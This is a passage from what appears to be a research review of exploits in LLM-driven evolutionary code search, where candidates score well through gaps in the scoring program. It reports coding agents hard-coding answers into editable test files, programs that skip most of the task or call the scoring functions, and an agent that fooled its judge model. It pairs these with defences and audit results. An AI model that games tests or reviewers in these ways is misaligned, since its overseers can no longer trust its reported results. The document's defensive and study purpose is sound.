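A search can also fit its candidates to the particular tasks it scores them on. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, looked for this in programs that four search systems wrote for ten contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition site. The contests ask for good solutions to problems that are too hard to solve exactly. The searches used public tests, and the researchers then scored the resulting programs on the private tests that decide the contest.

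In nine of about 30 combinations of system and contest, the public score rose but the private result got worse. Three of these losses were large, at 489, 1,610 and 1,995 rating points. Nine or ten others improved on both, and the rest showed no change on the private tests. In one contest, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both raised their public scores, but OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. In another, three of the four systems overfitted. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the system does.

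They also classified the edits in all their runs, including those on mathematical problems. The most common type changes numerical constants. This is an easy way to fit a program to particular tests, but the study does not check whether such edits caused the private losses.

Varied training tasks should help. Cheng and colleagues report that, when scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines, programs evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on unseen workloads, and that including varied patterns reduced the problem. The experiment they cite for this compares training on 3 percent of the training data with training on all of it. The curves look similar, and the methods rank in the same order. A small but varied sample may therefore be enough. If so, someone with limited computing time should add new kinds of tasks before adding more of the same kind.

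Cheng and colleagues also recommend a penalty for long programs, because a program needs extra code to memorise special cases. On a problem with noisy network measurements, OpenEvolve produced a 174-line program that generalised better than GEPA's 868-line program. The systems differ in other ways too, so length may not be the reason.

### Choosing the final program

The easiest protection is to use the training score to make a shortlist and other tasks to make the final choice. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the top scorer among 320 candidates has an expected goal value of 1.7. Choosing the candidate that is truly best at the goal from the ten highest scorers raises this to about 2.6. No real test identifies that candidate perfectly, but it can still recover part of the difference.

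Even 100 extra tasks would help identify the better candidate. The two planning heuristics solved 42.5 and 51.1 percent of the held-out tasks. If they had the same success rates on 100 new tasks, with independent results, the better heuristic would solve more of them about 89 percent of the time. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, testing ten finalists would take at most 500 hours of computing, or about 31 hours on 16 processor cores.

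These tasks must be separate from the ones used to measure the final result, and for planning tasks it makes sense to separate whole domains. Ten tasks about delivering parcels have much in common, so solving five of them is weak evidence that a candidate can solve other kinds of task.

The same extra tasks can show when to stop the search. Testing every candidate on them would take a lot of computation, but the search could test only those that set a new record on the training score. If 320 scores came in random order, only about six would be records. A real search produces more because its candidates improve over time, but the number should still be manageable. The user keeps the record-setting candidate with the highest count on the extra tasks and ends the search once new records no longer raise that count.

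Training and held-out conditions differed from the first iteration of the planning experiment, so stopping early would not have prevented the reversal. The misleading score came from a run with only about 131 evaluated candidates. A better fix would be to shrink the memory limit in proportion to the time limit. A training task gets 30 seconds, a sixtieth of the held-out time, and a sixtieth of 8 gigabytes is about 140 megabytes. That may be too little for the planner to load some tasks, so the limit should apply only to the situations it stores during the search. A heuristic that fills its memory too quickly would then fail in training too.

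## How do candidates raise the score without doing the task?

A *scorer exploit* is a candidate that earns a high score through a gap in the scoring program without doing the task. The gap is usually a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down. For example, anyone who asks for a cheap way to copy data to several data centres expects the data to arrive, but if the scoring program only adds up transfer costs, a plan that sends nothing gets the best score.

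Exploits can arise by accident. When Poudel and colleagues evolved their rules for trimming a language model's working memory, one edit dropped the step that shortens the list of items to keep. The rule then kept everything and scored 95.6, the same score as discarding nothing, because the scoring program never compared the list's length with the budget. A fairly small model wrote the edit, which looks like a mistake rather than a plan. Other exploits are more elaborate. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, one participant describes a program that created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it.

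### How one exploit fills a population

The search treats an exploit like any other high-scoring program, so the exploit soon becomes a parent. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), the search has five islands with at most five programs each. It picks the parent from the top fifth of an island 70 percent of the time, and in an island of five that is only the best program. Once an exploit leads an island, about 70 percent of the new candidates there are edits of it. The search also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 candidates, so an exploit can reach all five islands in two rounds of copying.

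Selection also works against repairing an exploit. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited 600 runs on five tasks. In one task, a program has to schedule 300 database transactions. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three and scored 21,277, while programs that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400. Fixing the exploit would cut the score by about four fifths, so the repaired program would have little chance of becoming a parent. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as the exploit.

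Even a rare exploit matters if people keep only the best result of many runs. On the transaction task, 3 of 120 runs (2.5 percent) ended with an exploit in first place. At that rate, someone who does 40 runs and keeps the top scorer ends up with an exploit 64 percent of the time.

An exploit can also displace a genuine program. In a later run by Poudel and colleagues, a genuine program scored 90.7 at iteration 1,073. By iteration 1,264, an exploit that scored 95.6 had replaced it as the best program, and the search did not keep the genuine program.

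A search can find an exploit and still produce a good solution. In Ishibashi and colleagues' task, programs had to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636, but two of the set-ups without protection against exploits reported scores above ten billion. After the researchers removed the impossible scores, the best remaining program in both set-ups was as good as any in the study. The search may have found it before the exploit appeared, or in a subpopulation (an "island") that the exploit hadn't reached.

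### What the scoring programs failed to check

The table lists cases from three studies. The "experts" in its first row are parts of a language model that each handle some of the input.

| Task | Unchecked requirement | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing experts on processors | Every expert is in use | Load looked well balanced with 97% of experts given no weight | Cheng and colleagues |
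| Sending data between clouds | All the data arrives | Costs fell by 90% because part of the data was never sent | Cheng and colleagues |
| Placing models on processors | The memory limit still applies | The program removed the limit and carried on | Cheng and colleagues |
| Discarding working memory | The result fits the budget | Same score as with no discarding | Poudel and colleagues |
| Scheduling transactions | All 300 are in the schedule | Five times the baseline score with three scheduled | Oved and colleagues |
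| Sending data between clouds | Prices match the real network | The plan cost a fraction of its true price | Oved and colleagues |
| Serving requests to a model | Most requests get an answer | Programs that answered 2% could win | Oved and colleagues |

Three of the five scoring programs that Oved and colleagues audited accepted candidates that skipped most of the task. How often this affected the winner varied a lot by task. On the request-serving task, the winner failed the check in 22 of 120 runs. On the data-transfer task, two of the 113 winners that the auditors could re-run sent no data, and two misreported prices.

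The other two tasks were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Their scoring programs check the complete output, and none of the 240 runs ended with an exploit.

### Does the form of the score matter?

To learn whether a success count or a continuous score leads to more exploits, one would run the same search with each and compare how often exploits appear. None of these studies did that, so most of what follows is reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

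A continuous score can reward a small exploit and then a slightly bigger one. If the score is transfer cost, leaving out one percent of the data improves the score, and leaving out two percent improves it more. A success test that requires all the data would reject the first step. The audit supports only part of this argument. All five tasks have continuous scores, including the two without exploits, and the tasks with exploits differ from those without in what their scoring programs check. Five tasks are too few to rule out that the form of the score matters, but a continuous score evidently doesn't have to lead to exploits.

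Candidates can also pass success tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers for 0.7 percent, Anthropic's Claude Code for 2.1 percent and Google's Gemini CLI for none. On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, the rates were 44, 33 and 22 percent. Hard-coding was much more common where a correct solution could fail, though the agents ran on models from 2025 and nine problems give only a rough idea of the rates.

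Each term added to a score plausibly also gives candidates another number to inflate. For example, even if a data-transfer scorer checks that all the data arrives, a program can still raise its score by understating prices. Nobody in these studies tested the effect by adding terms one by one and counting the exploits.

In planning, a heuristic could in principle recognise the 100 training tasks and lead the planner along stored plans. In a search that starts from FF, a success count would not reward this, but a time-decay score would reward it on nearly every task. A finer score leaves candidates more room to raise it, whether through real improvement or through exploits.

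Partial credit for broken rules needs particular care. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, suggests scores such as −10,000 for exploits. It also recommends soft penalties for programs that come close to meeting a constraint, so that near misses score higher than hopeless attempts. The two suggestions can conflict. Suppose the transaction scorer subtracted 10,000 points multiplied by the share of transactions left out. The exploit leaves out 99 percent, so it would still score 11,377, compared with 4,400 for the honest programs. The multiplier would have to exceed about 17,000 to bring the exploit below them. Replacing the whole score with −10,000 would also do this, but a program that schedules 299 transactions would then score no better than one that schedules three.

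The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* faced the same choice on a geometry problem that required a set of planes to cut every edge of a shape. One of them wanted partial credit but warned that cutting 99 percent of the edges is very different from cutting them all. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that incomplete solutions could guide the search without outscoring complete ones.

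### Checking every requirement before scoring

The most direct defence is to test each requirement first and give no credit to a candidate that fails one. After finding the exploit, Poudel and colleagues made the scoring program reject any rule that kept the wrong number of items. They also repaired the two rules that had used it to score 95.6 and tested them again with 88 percent of the memory discarded, slightly more than during the search. One scored 68.2, close to the better hand-designed rules, and the other scored 27.0, well below all of them.

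Such a check takes almost no computing time, but somebody has to think of the requirement. AlphaEvolve's developers listed common exploits in a prompt, which a model used to review each of the mathematicians' experiments before the experiment started. The review caught many problems, but exploits remained common, and one participant said that the system was often cheating when they thought it was doing well.

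A check can also test a requirement only approximately. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* about conditions that must hold everywhere but are tested only at certain points. If a function must never fall below zero and the scorer checks only 1,000 points, a candidate can pass even if it falls below zero between them.

A simpler check is to reject scores that are too good to be true. In the circle problem, the circles have a total area of at most 1, which limits the sum of the *n* radii to

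√(*n*/π) = √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

No genuine solution can score above 3, so Ishibashi and colleagues lost none by removing scores above that limit. A limit based on observed scores is riskier. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) discarded every score above 0.015 on the data-transfer task, because genuine programs reached about 0.01 while exploits typically exceeded 0.015. This limit would also discard a genuine program that scored above 0.015, and it keeps any exploit that scores lower.

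### Restricting which code may change

Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only edit marked parts. The removed memory limit and the missing data both came from full rewrites. Cheng and colleagues give no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. They advise starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs bigger structural changes.

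The search system must enforce any restriction on which code candidates may change. OpenEvolve lets users mark the part of a program that may change, but Poudel and colleagues found that the version they used did not enforce the markers, and its standard prompt did not mention them to the model. The exploit that replaced their 90.7-point program was an edit outside the marked part. They estimate that a fix would take about ten lines of code.

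A stricter method overwrites the important parts of each candidate just before testing it. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, evolved code to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their system inserts its own training data, test data and error measure, whatever the candidate contains. This also rules out honest improvements to the error measure, a restriction that Jin and colleagues accept. The search still cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds.

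Restricting edits does not restrict what the edited code does when it runs. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, one program looked for the running scoring functions, used them to score several plans and submitted the best one. Running the candidate in a separate process that cannot reach the scorer would prevent this.

Gestrin and Seipp's setup is well protected against such exploits because only the heuristic evolves, while the planner stays fixed. The planner builds each plan from permitted actions and checks that it reaches the goal. A bad estimate can slow the planner down or make it discard a useful state, but it can't make the planner accept a wrong plan. The heuristic runs inside the planner, so its code might be able to tamper with the planner's memory. Still, an exploit is unlikely to explain the best heuristic's lead of 16 held-out tasks.

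### Re-running the winners

Oved and colleagues re-ran programs after the search and checked the output with separate code. They went through each search's candidates in order and re-ran a candidate only if its score would beat the best one that had passed so far. This took about six re-runs per search, compared with 200 for checking every candidate.

This check takes few resources, but it comes too late to help the search. In three transaction runs, all the top programs were exploits, so the auditors had to drop those runs. Some programs also can't be rerun, including seven of the 120 winners on the data-transfer task.

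The programs that misreported prices passed the check for complete delivery. Re-running them did not reveal the error, because the same faulty calculation produced the same low costs each time. Oved and colleagues caught them only by comparing the network in each program's answer with the one in the task.

### Review by a second model

A language model can read each candidate and judge whether it really attempts the task. Gabor and colleagues tested seven models as judges on 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were confirmed exploits. The table shows six of the judges. "Flawed" problems are the nine whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers.

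| Judge | False alarms, sound problems | Missed, sound problems | False alarms, flawed problems | Missed, flawed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The better judges made no mistakes on sound problems, but only four or five of the 12 exploits were on those problems. Even a judge that misses 40 percent of exploits would catch five out of five about 8 percent of the time. People reviewed only solutions that at least one method had flagged, plus a few spot checks, so exploits that fooled every method would not show up in the table.

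Across all 308 solutions, GPT-5 missed 16.7 percent of the exploits and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. Gabor and colleagues compare this with results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's longer and more complex tasks, the miss rate was the same and the false alarm rate was 4.6 percent.

Missing an exploit matters more in a search than in a one-off review, because a single accepted exploit can become a parent of later candidates. If a judge misses each exploit independently with probability 1/6, the chance that at least one of four gets through is 52 percent. But exploits in a real run are often copies of each other, so a judge tends to catch all of them or none.

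Gabor and colleagues also tried two detection methods that use fewer resources. The first was to keep some tests hidden, and 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were exploits, three used shortcuts that don't work in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other shortcut solutions by Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones. The second method, watching for changes to the test files, mostly flagged Gemini cleaning up after it had already solved the problem.

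Ishibashi and colleagues had a model review every candidate for exploits during the search, so that flagged programs could not become parents. When the stronger of two models wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8 percent of candidates in one set-up and 16.6 percent in another. It flagged none from the weaker model. They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models on one task. Gabor and colleagues found the opposite trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, with the newer and more capable ones exploiting the tests less.

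The review used up part of a fixed budget, so with the stronger model the search produced about a quarter fewer candidates. It also brought no visible gain in quality:

| Set-up with the stronger model | Best sum of radii with review | Best sum without review, scores above 3 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the history of earlier attempts | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| No access to the history | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |

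Each result is the best of only two runs, and nobody measured how often the reviewer was wrong. On a task where exploits produce absurd scores, a simple limit seems to work as well as review. Review should be more useful when an exploit looks like an ordinary good result, as Poudel and colleagues' 95.6 did.

A search may also produce candidates that fool its reviewer. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that received part of its reward from a judge model. During training, the agent filled its answers with increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted wrong answers. An additional style check stopped this. Evolutionary search keeps the candidates that pass, even though it doesn't train the model, so those that exploit a weakness in the reviewer can spread through the population just as those that exploit a gap in the scorer can.

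### How much of the gain survives an audit

Oved and colleagues compared three search methods with independent attempts, a much simpler approach that asks the model for a fresh program each time and keeps the best. Each method could use the same number of *tokens*, the pieces of text that models read and write. For the cases reported both before and after the audit, the table gives the best score from the search divided by the best score from independent attempts.

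| Task and search method | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions, AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| Transactions, OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Transactions, EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Data transfer, EvoX | 1.08 | 1.05 |

The audit reduced a fivefold advantage to 2 percent and changed which method ranked first on the transaction task. Across the 15 combinations of task and method, the search was at most 5 percent better in 12, including one where it was slightly worse. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28 percent better.

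The audit explains only some of the small margins. Studies often give evolutionary search and independent attempts the same number of programs, although a program from evolutionary search uses about six times as many tokens. On the Heilbronn problem, where there were no exploits, counting tokens instead of programs reduced AdaEvolve's advantage from 32 to 23 percent. On the transaction task, it only reduced the audited advantage from 3 to 2 percent, so the exploit accounted for nearly all of the original advantage.

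These margins are probably too low for long searches, because the comparison stops while the search is still improving and independent attempts have mostly levelled off. They also depend on the model, which was GPT-5 mini in the main results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search was 30 percent better on average over the three systems tasks after the same audit, and 53 to 59 percent better on data transfer.
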